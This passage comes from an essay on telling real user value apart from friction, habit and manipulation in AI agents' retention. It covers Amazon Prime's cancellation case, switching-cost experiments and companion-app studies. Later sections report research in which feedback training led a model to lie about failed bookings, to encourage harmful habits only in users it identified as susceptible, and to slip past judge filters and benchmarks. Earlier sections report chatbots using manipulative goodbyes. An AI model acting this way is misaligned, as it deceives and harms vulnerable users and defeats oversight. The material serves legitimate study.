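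People inside Amazon disagreed about which measure to follow. The FTC alleged that the company's designers and researchers had identified accidental sign-ups as a problem and persuaded managers to try clearer sign-up pages in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each time, subscriptions fell and managers reversed the change. Amazon judged the Prime division largely by its subscription numbers and the design team partly by how many customer frustrations it removed, and at a meeting in 2018 each side argued for the result it was judged on. An internal memo from 2020 acknowledged that clearer pages would leave only "intentional and genuine members", and called such projects "a bad guy to total Prime member balance".

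According to the FTC, one Amazon executive argued in defence that people who unknowingly joined Prime would discover how good it was and stay. That may be true of some of them. Amazon could have found out how many by telling these members they had joined and asking whether they wanted to stay.

After discussions with European authorities, Amazon let customers in Europe cancel with two clicks from July 2022, but it kept the old process in the United States for another nine months. Comparing the change in European cancellations with the American trend would have given Amazon at least a rough estimate of the obstacles' effect.

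In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to make Prime easy to cancel. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people. According to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), Amazon and the executives whom the FTC had sued did not admit guilt, and the company said it works hard to make joining and cancelling simple. Riley's *FTC Greenlights Amazon Prime Trial For Next Week* (2025) reported that a judge had found that Amazon broke at least one requirement of the law on online subscriptions, but had left a jury to decide whether cancellation was simple enough. The case settled two days after the trial opened, before the jury had decided that question.

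The $2.5 billion settlement is large for a consumer case, but it amounts to about five weeks of Prime's subscription fees for a process that ran for about seven years. Arizona's complaint puts those fees at $25 billion a year worldwide.

### What makes an AI agent hard to leave

Amazon's website made it hard for customers to leave, but leaving an AI agent can be hard even if one click ends the subscription. The switching cost is everything a customer loses by moving to a rival, including money, time and usefulness. A customer who faces a switching cost of $120 and looks a year ahead will stay even if a rival would be worth $9 a month more to them, because they would gain only $108 over the year. High retention then shows only that no rival is better by more than the switching cost.

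With AI agents, most of this cost comes from four things:

- **Stored memory.** The agent keeps facts the user has told it and records of earlier conversations.
- **Learned preferences.** It has adapted to how the user likes emails written or flights chosen. This may be spread over thousands of corrections, with no list that anyone could copy.
- **Integrations.** Someone has connected it to a calendar, accounting software or a company's databases, and would have to rebuild and test each connection.
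- **Delegated accounts.** It has permission to log in, pay bills and answer messages on the user's behalf. If the user leaves, a standing task may stop without anyone noticing.

The more customers use an agent, the harder it becomes to leave. Cheating is more profitable when customers find it harder to leave, so the agent's owner has the least reason to treat its longest-standing customers well.

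Of the four, memory has become the easiest to move. In March 2026, Google began letting people import memories and whole conversation histories from other assistants into its assistant, Gemini. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) says that starting again with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". To move memories, users paste a prepared request into the old assistant, then copy its summary of what it knows into Gemini. To move conversations, they download an archive from the old provider and upload it, which may take up to a day according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. The archive can be up to 5 gigabytes, but Google does not accept project files. At launch, the import tools excluded business accounts, people under 18 and users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland.

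Claude has a similar tool that works by copy and paste in both directions and lets users review the imported entries. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes imports as experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Someone who used their old assistant mostly for family matters could therefore lose many of the details it had stored.

Copying and pasting also relies on the old agent to list everything it knows. Anthropic's prepared request includes instructions to leave nothing out and to confirm that the list is complete, but an agent that has learned to keep customers could omit things anyway, and few users would notice. It is safer to have the provider's software produce an archive without involving the agent. Companies also have more reason to build tools for arriving users than for departing ones.

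A person who mainly chats can now use these tools to change assistants in an afternoon. But none of them moves integrations or delegated accounts, so a firm whose agent files invoices in four systems still faces much of the old difficulty of switching.

### The easy-exit test

A company can measure how much of its retention comes from friction by removing the friction for some customers, chosen at random. It needs three groups of customers whose subscriptions are due for renewal:

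1. The first group goes through the ordinary process.
2. The second receives a clear reminder of the price and the renewal date, with a button that cancels in one step. Customers who ignore it still renew.
3. The third has to make an active choice between two equally prominent buttons, one to stay and one to leave. The service stops for customers who choose neither, but they can restart it with one click and lose nothing. The company counts those who return within a month as having stayed.

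Retention in the second group probably overstates the share of customers who want to stay, because some people who ignore a reminder would have left if they had read it. In the third group, some people who value the service will overlook both the choice and the chance to return, so retention there is probably too low. The true share should lie between the two rates.

Suppose a company compares two versions of its agent. The new version handles cancellations itself and asks people for their reasons before it lets them go. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

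| Version | Ordinary process | Reminder and one-step exit | Active choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% stay | 76% stay | 72% stay |
| New | 85% stay | 74% stay | 65% stay |

The new version's ordinary renewal rate is 5 percentage points higher than the old version's. But friction accounts for 11 to 20 points of the new version's retention and only 4 to 8 points of the old version's. The old version leads by 2 points when people can leave easily and by 7 when they have to choose whether to stay. The company should keep the old version, or keep the new one and replace its farewell conversation with a cancel button.

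To have an 80% chance of detecting the 7-point difference, the company needs about 700 customers in each active-choice group. For the 2-point difference, it needs about 7,300 in each group with a one-step exit. A large company could run the test on a small share of its customers and lose little revenue.

A few details can spoil the result:

- An easy exit offered to existing customers for the first time releases everyone who has been meaning to leave for years. The drop is real, but it does not predict how many will leave each month from then on. To find that out, the company should assign new customers to the groups when they sign up and follow them through several renewals.
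- If new customers hear about the easy exit before they sign up, more of them may join, as the newspaper experiment suggests. The company should then compare how many customers it still has after a year for every thousand people who saw the offer.
- Activity is a poor substitute for the test. A member who watches no films for a month has probably lost interest, but an agent can sort email for years without its owner ever opening the app. It can also create activity of its own by sending summaries that nobody reads.

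The test detects only the friction it removes. Habit and emotional attachment, for example, can keep people with an agent even when leaving takes one click.

### When switching costs come from real investment

A one-step exit also leaves other obstacles to switching in place. Someone who can cancel with one click may still stay because the agent holds three years of notes. A company can measure the effect of these obstacles by adding a fourth group, which receives the same reminder and button plus a complete export of its data, a list of every connected account and a free month to run the old agent alongside a new one. The amount by which this group's retention falls below the second group's is the part due to what customers would otherwise have lost by leaving.

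That part is not necessarily a sign of bad design. Suppose an assistant that knows a customer well is worth $50 a month to them. A rival would be worth $20 a month for the first three months, while it learned the customer's habits, and $60 a month after that. By switching, the customer would lose $90 over the first three months and then gain $10 a month, so they would need a year to break even. A customer who expects to need an assistant for ten months is right to stay. The switching cost comes from the time the customer and the agent have spent working well together.

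Now suppose an export of the customer's data would shorten the learning period to one month. The same customer would then break even four months after switching and would be better off leaving. If the company could provide that export cheaply and does not, it is keeping the customer by obstruction, even though the knowledge it holds came from useful work. For each switching cost, a designer can therefore ask whether the company could reduce it without making the agent worse for customers who stay. The company could usually export notes and provide a readable list of connected accounts and standing tasks, but it often cannot transfer what a model has learned from thousands of small corrections.

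New customers' choices are a further check, because these customers have not yet invested anything in the agent. If an agent keeps 90% of its old customers but most new customers who try it alongside a rival choose the rival, its retention probably reflects what the old customers have invested in it more than its current quality. It may still be the right agent for them, but their renewals are not a good reason for the company to give everyone else the same version.

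## When products are built to bring people back

People who can leave an agent with one click may still open it every day out of habit, because everyone they know uses it, or because they have grown attached to it. A company records these visits the same way as visits by people who find the agent useful. Much of the evidence comes from social media, where companies have selected for return visits for years.

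### Impulsive and reflective preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why people spend hours on websites and then regret it. It compares them to party guests who empty a bowl of potato chips but hope the host doesn't refill it. The paper models a user as having an impulsive self, which takes the next item if it appeals, and a reflective self, which considers the whole session. It treats only the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

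The user goes through a series of items, such as videos or a chatbot's replies. Four numbers describe the session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of what the user would otherwise do with the time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then takes the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

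The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective self and cost it W each. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self foresees all this and does not open the app if the net benefit is negative. With v = 3 and W = 1, the results are:

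| Product | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| People want more of it | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Harder to put down | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Much harder to put down | 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 | 0 |

If sessions grow from two items to three, the company cannot tell from their length whether the benefit to users rose to 6 or fell to 3. If it keeps making the product harder to put down, sessions get longer until users gain nothing from them. If it goes slightly further, users quit altogether, just after engagement has peaked.

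A product can also hold people's attention by being slow to give them what they need. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An agent that spreads one answer over five messages has the same effect.

In this model, return visits are a better signal than session length because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore advise companies to be suspicious of a change that lengthens sessions while fewer people visit. But they point out that content embedded elsewhere can draw people in before the reflective self can refuse. A notification from an agent could do the same. The model also leaves out habits that form over time.

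### What people engage with and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two on Twitter. The site's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, and Twitter's experiments had shown that this increased the time people spent there. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

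Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and left readers with a worse opinion of their political opponents. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general but a bad one for politics, and a company that looked only at the overall average would have missed this.

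Ranking by stated preferences has its own problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets by what each user said they wanted, the selection was less angry, but mainly because fewer tweets came from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side remained about as common. Ranking the less hostile tweet higher when two were equally wanted greatly reduced this hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. The effect could differ on a real platform, which has far more than twenty tweets to choose from.

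### How much use is habit

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) measured habit and self-control with an experiment on about 2,000 American adults. An app on participants' phones recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from this time over three weeks.

The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary by the same researchers, reports that six weeks after the payments ended, the group still spent 12 minutes a day less on the apps than the others did. If people had been using these apps only for what they got out of them each day, a temporary payment should have had no lasting effect.

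The researchers also let some participants set their own daily time limits. The limits were optional, but 89% used them, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone happy with how much they use their phone would have little reason to pay for it. Allcott and colleagues estimate from these results that people would use social media 31% less without self-control problems.

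The 31% comes from an economic model and applies to people who volunteered for a study of phone use in 2020. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, so offering the tool without that help would probably have had less effect. Overuse also doesn't mean that people would be better off without the product. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to them. The paid reduction improved well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations.

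Habit also has harmless causes. Someone who learns to use a coding agent well will use it more, and a long break might leave them out of practice. Designers should worry about habitual use that people would rather avoid. The 2022 paper found that people pay little attention to how their habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. If so, some will keep opening an app that does them no good, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues' far-sighted users would have quit.

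### Products that users wish did not exist

People may also return to a product because staying away has come to hurt them. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. Those who used TikTok would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of access, and $39 when fewer others on campus used it. The same users would pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone on their campus, themselves included.

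Fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a product they wished did not exist. Much of the $55 therefore reflects their wish not to be the only one left out. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), the published version, concludes that TikTok and Instagram benefit these students by the standard measure but leave them worse off once harm to non-users is counted.

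These were students, and their answers concerned four weeks on one campus, so other users may feel differently. But the result shows a weakness in ordinary experiments. An A/B test that takes a product away from one person while their friends keep it measures the $55 but not the $24. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company in this position can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. For example, an AI agent could arrange meetings quickly with people who have the same agent and keep everyone else waiting.

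### Signals other than engagement

Companies do have commercial reasons to look beyond engagement. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected evidence at a workshop with 18 participants, most of them from large platforms. Two examples show quality signals reducing use at first and increasing it later:

- YouTube gave a lower rank to videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people watched 0.5% less. After three months, they watched more than a comparison group without the change.
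- Facebook removed several quality measures, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, this group saw about 0.4% more posts than other users. After two years, its members were less active.

A two-week test would have favoured clickbait in both cases. The delays resemble those in Pandora's advertising experiment, where listeners took more than a year to react fully.

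The evidence for surveys is weaker. Several platforms ask users about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time, and train models to predict the answers. Some reported that posts with better predicted answers were associated with higher long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. One platform's predictions typically correlated only about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Most people also choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube has used a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

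Engagement still has value. Ranking posts by predicted engagement retains more users than showing them in chronological order, and the difference lasts for months or years. Users whom Twitter kept on the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. But participants in Milli and colleagues' study only slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so people can use a product much more while getting very little more of what they say they want.

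Better retention is not evidence of greater well-being either. Even large changes to ranking typically shift measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. A quality signal that brings people back is commercially useful, but the company still has to find out whether the visits benefit users.

### Training a chatbot for longer conversations

Chai is an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its users' behaviour to make the chatbot more engaging. The chatbot, small and crude by today's standards, wrote four replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one to send.

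The company tried three reward models, each with its own group of new users, and compared them with a chatbot that had none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that increased conversation length the most improved retention the least, so a company that selected by conversation length would have picked the version that kept the fewest of these users. The margin of error on each retention figure is about 4.5 points, so the retention gap between the first two rows is probably real.

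Asking for a different reply is a small complaint, and complaints seem to carry more information than praise. On Chai, 84% of rated replies got the maximum of four stars. Choosing replies that were likely to get four stars did not significantly change conversation length, but avoiding those likely to get one star lengthened conversations by 8.7%. Cunningham and colleagues likewise report that the few users who hide or vote down posts help platforms identify poor ones.

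Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk longer and come back more often are enjoying themselves. They did not check whether users were better off, a serious omission for a product that offers friendship.

### When a companion app won't say goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives it a chance to change their minds about leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

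The researchers had a language model play the user in 1,200 short conversations on six popular companion apps, each ending with a goodbye. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye used an emotionally manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellness, never used one, so these tactics are not inevitable in companion apps. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they are not limited to users who are already attached.

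To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people imagined receiving such a reply and rated, from 0 to 100, how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Inclination to quit |
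|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

All five manipulative replies made people stay longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves more. Promising one more thing worked largely by making people curious, while anger led people to respond to the other four. When the researchers tested the promise again with 1,160 people, it did not increase enjoyment. They also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave.

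A company that selected by both time spent and cancellations would reject the clinging and threatening replies but keep the promise of one more thing, because it held people longest without making them more inclined to quit. Mild dark patterns survived selection in the same way in the subscription experiments. But people rated the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Asking a sample of users whether the chatbot tried to stop them leaving might therefore reveal manipulation that doesn't show up in cancellations.

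People were only predicting whether they would quit an imaginary app, so we don't know how many would really have left, or whether resentment builds up when the same thing happens every night. In the conversation experiment, participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to. People with their own reason to go, such as a bus to catch, might ignore the reply.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives some idea of what happens over months. It draws on interviews with 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, most of whom shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete her companion after her exams but began to doubt the decision when it said farewell. Another had to keep reassuring her companion that she loved it. A third used up her free daily messages arguing with hers and then had to pay for more. When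 one participant wanted to break up, the companion threatened to kill itself.

Chen and Hiniker attribute this behaviour to designs that serve the companies' interests, but interviews can't establish that. The companion that made the suicide threat was a user-made character based on a mentally ill character in a book, so the chatbot may have been playing the part. Several participants were using general-purpose chatbots instead of companion apps. Selection by engagement could also produce clinging behaviour without anyone designing it. The study shows that such behaviour occurs and affects people, but it can't show how common it is, because it had 16 participants, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships.

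### Companionship and loneliness

Some of the same participants valued their companions highly. One said his companion was worth the $40 he paid because it helped his mental health, and another felt less lonely while travelling. De Freitas and colleagues had earlier found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. But *Love, Actually?* (2026), a randomised trial that Chen and Hiniker cite, found that for some groups a companion takes time and energy away from relationships with people.

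Both findings can be true of the same person, who may feel less lonely in the evenings while their friendships weaken. Comparing heavy users with light users would not show which effect is larger, because people who are already lonely may use companions more.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model helps explain why return visits are a poor guide to whether a companion benefits people. The net benefit of a session depends on W, the value of what the person would otherwise do. For someone with nobody to call, W is low, and a companion may do a lot of good. But if the companion gradually replaces a person's friends, W falls, and each session looks more beneficial even though the person's life has got worse. Retention would rise in both cases. To distinguish them, a company has to track people's other relationships and compare them with those of similar people who do not have the companion.

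### Paying people to take a break

A company can find out how much of its agent's use is habit by paying some users to stop for four weeks, which is long enough for habits to weaken and for people to try alternatives.

1. Ask a random sample of users for the smallest sum they would accept to give up the agent for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, make some of them count. For a few users, the computer draws a random offer, and anyone whose stated sum is no higher than the offer receives the offer and stops. People who exaggerate may miss an offer they would have liked, and people who name too little may have to stop for less than the agent is worth to them.
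2. Offer the other users a fixed payment for a four-week break. Choose half of those who accept at random to take it, and let the rest continue as usual. Comparing people who accept with people who refuse would be misleading, because those who refuse probably value the agent more.
3. After the break, ask both groups for their price again. Also measure whatever the agent is supposed to improve, such as finished work or loneliness, and ask what people did instead.
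4. Restore access without sending reminders, and record how much each group uses the agent over the next six weeks.

With invented numbers, the results for two agents might look like this:

| Measure | Work assistant | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Price to give it up, before | $40 | $40 |
| Price afterwards, without a break | $40 | $40 |
| Price afterwards, with a break | $42 | $22 |
| Later use, compared with the group that took no break | −3% | −35% |
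| Life during the break | Less work finished | No lonelier, saw friends more |

Both agents seemed equally valuable at first. The break made the work assistant's users slightly more aware of what it did for them, while the companion's users found they could do without much of what it provided. If the companion's users had become lonelier and still asked for less money afterwards, the lower price would have been harder to interpret, because people may undervalue something once they are out of the habit of using it. The company therefore needs to measure outcomes such as loneliness as well as prices.

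Stopping suddenly could hurt someone who depends on a companion. De Freitas and colleagues mention that users of the companion app Replika reacted with something like grief when it removed erotic role-play. Participants should be able to end the break at any time. Paying them to cut down, as Allcott and colleagues did, is gentler than paying them to stop.

The company can also let people limit their own use, but it has to offer the limit prominently. According to internal Meta documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, but 35% left it on when it was the default. Low use of a limit hidden in a menu therefore does not show that people are content.

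If people use an agent with colleagues or classmates, the company should also ask each person, as Bursztyn and colleagues did, how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, for everyone in their group to lose it at the same time. If people would pay to keep their own access but would also pay to have the agent removed for everyone, breaks given to one person at a time will overstate its value. The company can check this by giving the break to randomly chosen teams and comparing them with teams that keep using the agent.

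### Long-run holdout groups

Paid breaks measure the value of the whole agent. To judge one feature that brings people back, such as daily reminders or a question at the end of every reply, a company can withhold it from a random group of users for a year or more. Facebook's holdout group looked more active after one month and less active after two years, so a company should decide in advance how long to wait before looking at the results.

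The company should count visits that people start themselves separately from visits that follow a notification, and ask both groups how much they would have to be paid to give up the agent. Suppose reminders raise visits from four a week to five, but both groups ask for $30. The extra visits are then probably worth little to the people who make them, and the company should not count them in the agent's favour.

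If the company also wants to measure well-being, it needs large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, like that of Allcott and colleagues' payments, it needs about 1,900 people in each group. For an effect of 0.05, it needs about 6,300. If a smaller test finds no change in well-being, there may still have been one that the test was too small to detect.

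Farewells are easier to test, because they happen often and the effect is immediate. The company can randomly replace some of the agent's replies to a goodbye with a plain farewell, then record how long people stay, whether they say goodbye again and whether they return the next day. If the agent's own replies keep people for another minute but don't make them more likely to return, the replies are only delaying people who have decided to leave. Some replies may be worth the delay, such as a warning that the user is about to miss a deadline. A reviewer can read a sample to check whether the agent told users something they needed to know.

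## Finding harm confined to a few susceptible people

When a company compares the ratings of two groups, or pays a sample of users to take a break, it learns about the average user. An agent can treat the average user well and still seriously harm a few susceptible people, meaning those it can lead by harmful means to give positive feedback. Public complaints are unlikely to expose this. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days partly because everyone was getting the same praise, but someone misled because they are lonely or trusting sees only their own conversation.

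### How an average hides a severe effect

Suppose 2% of an agent's users are susceptible, and a company tests a new version that is slightly better for everyone else. With invented ratings on a five-point scale, the results might look like this:

| Users | Immediate rating, old version | Immediate rating, new version | Hindsight rating, old version | Hindsight rating, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
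| Susceptible (2%) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Others (98%) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Everyone | 3.99 | 4.01 | 4.00 | 4.04 |

Susceptible users' hindsight ratings fall by 3 points, yet both averages go up. Waiting for hindsight ratings does not help, because a gain of 0.1 points for 98% of users outweighs a loss of 3 points for the other 2% in the average.

Counting very bad outcomes detects harm to a few susceptible people better than averaging does. If 1% of users normally give the lowest hindsight rating, but all susceptible users of the new version give it, the share of lowest ratings rises from 1% to about 3%. With about 770 hindsight ratings per version, the company has an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

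The company could also look at susceptible users separately, but it would first have to identify them. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Only a quarter of the people it flags are susceptible, because other users far outnumber them. Even so, the flagged group's average hindsight rating falls by about 0.66 points. If individual ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point, about 70 ratings per version are enough to detect this drop.

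### Training on the best and worst conversations

Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user feedback can produce an agent that harms only some of its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained open model, and put it in four simulated settings. Another language model played the users and rated the agent's answers from 1 to 10. At first, all the simulated users were susceptible.

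| Setting | The user's situation | What the agent learned to do | Rating before training | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Is tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | Wants a reservation, but the booking tool fails | Claim that it succeeded | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to do something risky | Leave out the dangers | 8.35 | 9.50 |
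| Politics | Asks for an opinion and hints at their own | Agree, however extreme the view | 6.76 | 9.62 |

In each round of training, the agent held 160 conversations that started from different situations. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the agent to write more like the first group and less like the second, then repeated this with the updated agent until ratings stopped rising.

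Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a user wanted to book a restaurant table for an anniversary. The booking tool returned an error, along with an instruction not to provide false information. The trained agent told the user it had booked the table. Users could not see the error and tended to give low ratings to an agent that admitted it. A hindsight rating, given after the couple arrived at the restaurant, would catch this lie.

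An agent trained only in the advice setting also began to lie in the booking setting. It claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and booking users gave it an average rating of 7.68. A company therefore cannot assume that the harm will stay in the part of the product whose feedback was used for training.

### Behaving well with the other 98%

Not every real user would reward harmful answers, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Before each conversation, the agent received notes about the user, like those many chatbots keep. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the agent learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

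The researchers illustrated this with two copies of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who had been shouting at his staff and his wife and wanted to stop. Both copies had the same message and history, and differed only in the character traits in the notes. The agent told the independent Mateo that facing the problem took courage and offered to explore its causes with him, but it told the trusting Mateo to shout more often.

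The users' ratings would have given no warning. The last column below combines the first two for a population in which 2% of users are susceptible:

| Agent | Rating by susceptible users | Rating by others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained with only susceptible users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% susceptible users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

Ordinary users hated the agent that encouraged everybody's bad habits, so any company would reject it. The selective agent, which encouraged bad habits only in susceptible users, pleased both groups. Its average rating rose by 0.39 points, and only 0.04 of that came from susceptible users.

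Notes that call someone gullible make susceptible users easy to identify, so the researchers also tried less obvious cues, with half of the users susceptible. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the agent learned that users who liked red were susceptible, and did so faster than it had learned from the notes about gullibility. In another version there were no notes and the first messages were identical, so the agent could recognise susceptible users only by how they replied. It still learned to target them, but less precisely. About 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with about 20% of those with other users.

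These additional experiments do not show that an agent could find a 2% minority from subtle hints. In the table's ratings, an agent that encourages bad habits gains 4.31 points over the untrained agent with a susceptible user and loses 5.37 with anyone else. By a rough calculation, encouragement therefore raises the expected rating only if the user is at least 55% likely to be susceptible. If half of all users are susceptible, a hint that is 1.25 times as common among them as among others is enough to reach that likelihood. If 2% are, the hint has to be about 61 times as common. A small minority is therefore at most risk when something identifies its members clearly, such as a stored note or an open admission of distress.

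### Why the safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing public safety-training data into each round. This had little effect, even when such data made up 75% of the total.

They then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a harm score with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no method was clearly best.

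In the therapy and politics settings, the agent became harmful even though the judge removed most of the harmful conversations. Some borderline conversations passed, and the better ratings for the more indulgent ones were apparently enough to cause this.

In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harm, even though the researchers had told it that booking users could not see errors and that hiding errors was deceptive. The booking agent stopped lying about reservations and started talking users out of making them. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but wondered whether reading so many subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the agent agreed that the subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. This is harder to catch than a lie about a reservation, which the user would discover on arriving at the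 cinema without a ticket.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change (higher scores are worse):

| Agent | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
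| Therapy, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The agent that lied about bookings scored exactly the same on these benchmarks as before training. The agent trained with safety data scored best, although it still encouraged harmful habits. The benchmarks contain nothing that marks a user as susceptible, so they do not trigger the harmful behaviour.

A developer who checked for harm by searching the agent's reasoning only for bad intentions would find few. When the researchers had a therapy agent write down its reasoning before answering, it nearly always argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. Sometimes it also planned to leave out the dangers, which a developer reading the reasoning could catch.

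### Would larger models behave better?

The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harm, but not how many real users do, because a language model supplied all the ratings. It also made harm unusually likely to earn good ratings, because the booking tool always failed and users who took a risk always enjoyed it. Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters became harmful too, but all the models tested were far weaker than today's best.

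Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied model size more systematically. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings, where half of the users were susceptible. For each model, they measured how much more harmfully it treated susceptible users than others. Larger models tended to have a smaller gap in the therapy setting (rank correlation between model size and gap −0.84) but a larger gap in the advice and politics settings (0.81 and 0.72, respectively).

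To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy. They told the model that it was a therapist, added notes saying that susceptible users were vulnerable, and removed the differences in how the two kinds of users wrote. The correlation came close to that in the therapy setting only after all three changes. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an explicit warning, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting a subtle sign, such as a message that asks for validation.

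A developer therefore cannot rely on a larger model to be safer, or on testing the model only before training. Three of the models treated both groups alike before training, yet one of them ended up with a larger gap than two smaller models from the same family. Of seven safety benchmarks, Eshuijs and colleagues found only the sycophancy benchmark useful, and only where the agent had to guess what the user wanted to hear.

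The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several answers to the same message, so the model could learn only from answers it already tended to give that user. Williams and colleagues picked the extremes from a large batch, so a single unusual answer that delighted a susceptible user could enter the training data. Companies that train on the answers users rate most enthusiastically take the same risk.

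### Signs of harm in real conversations

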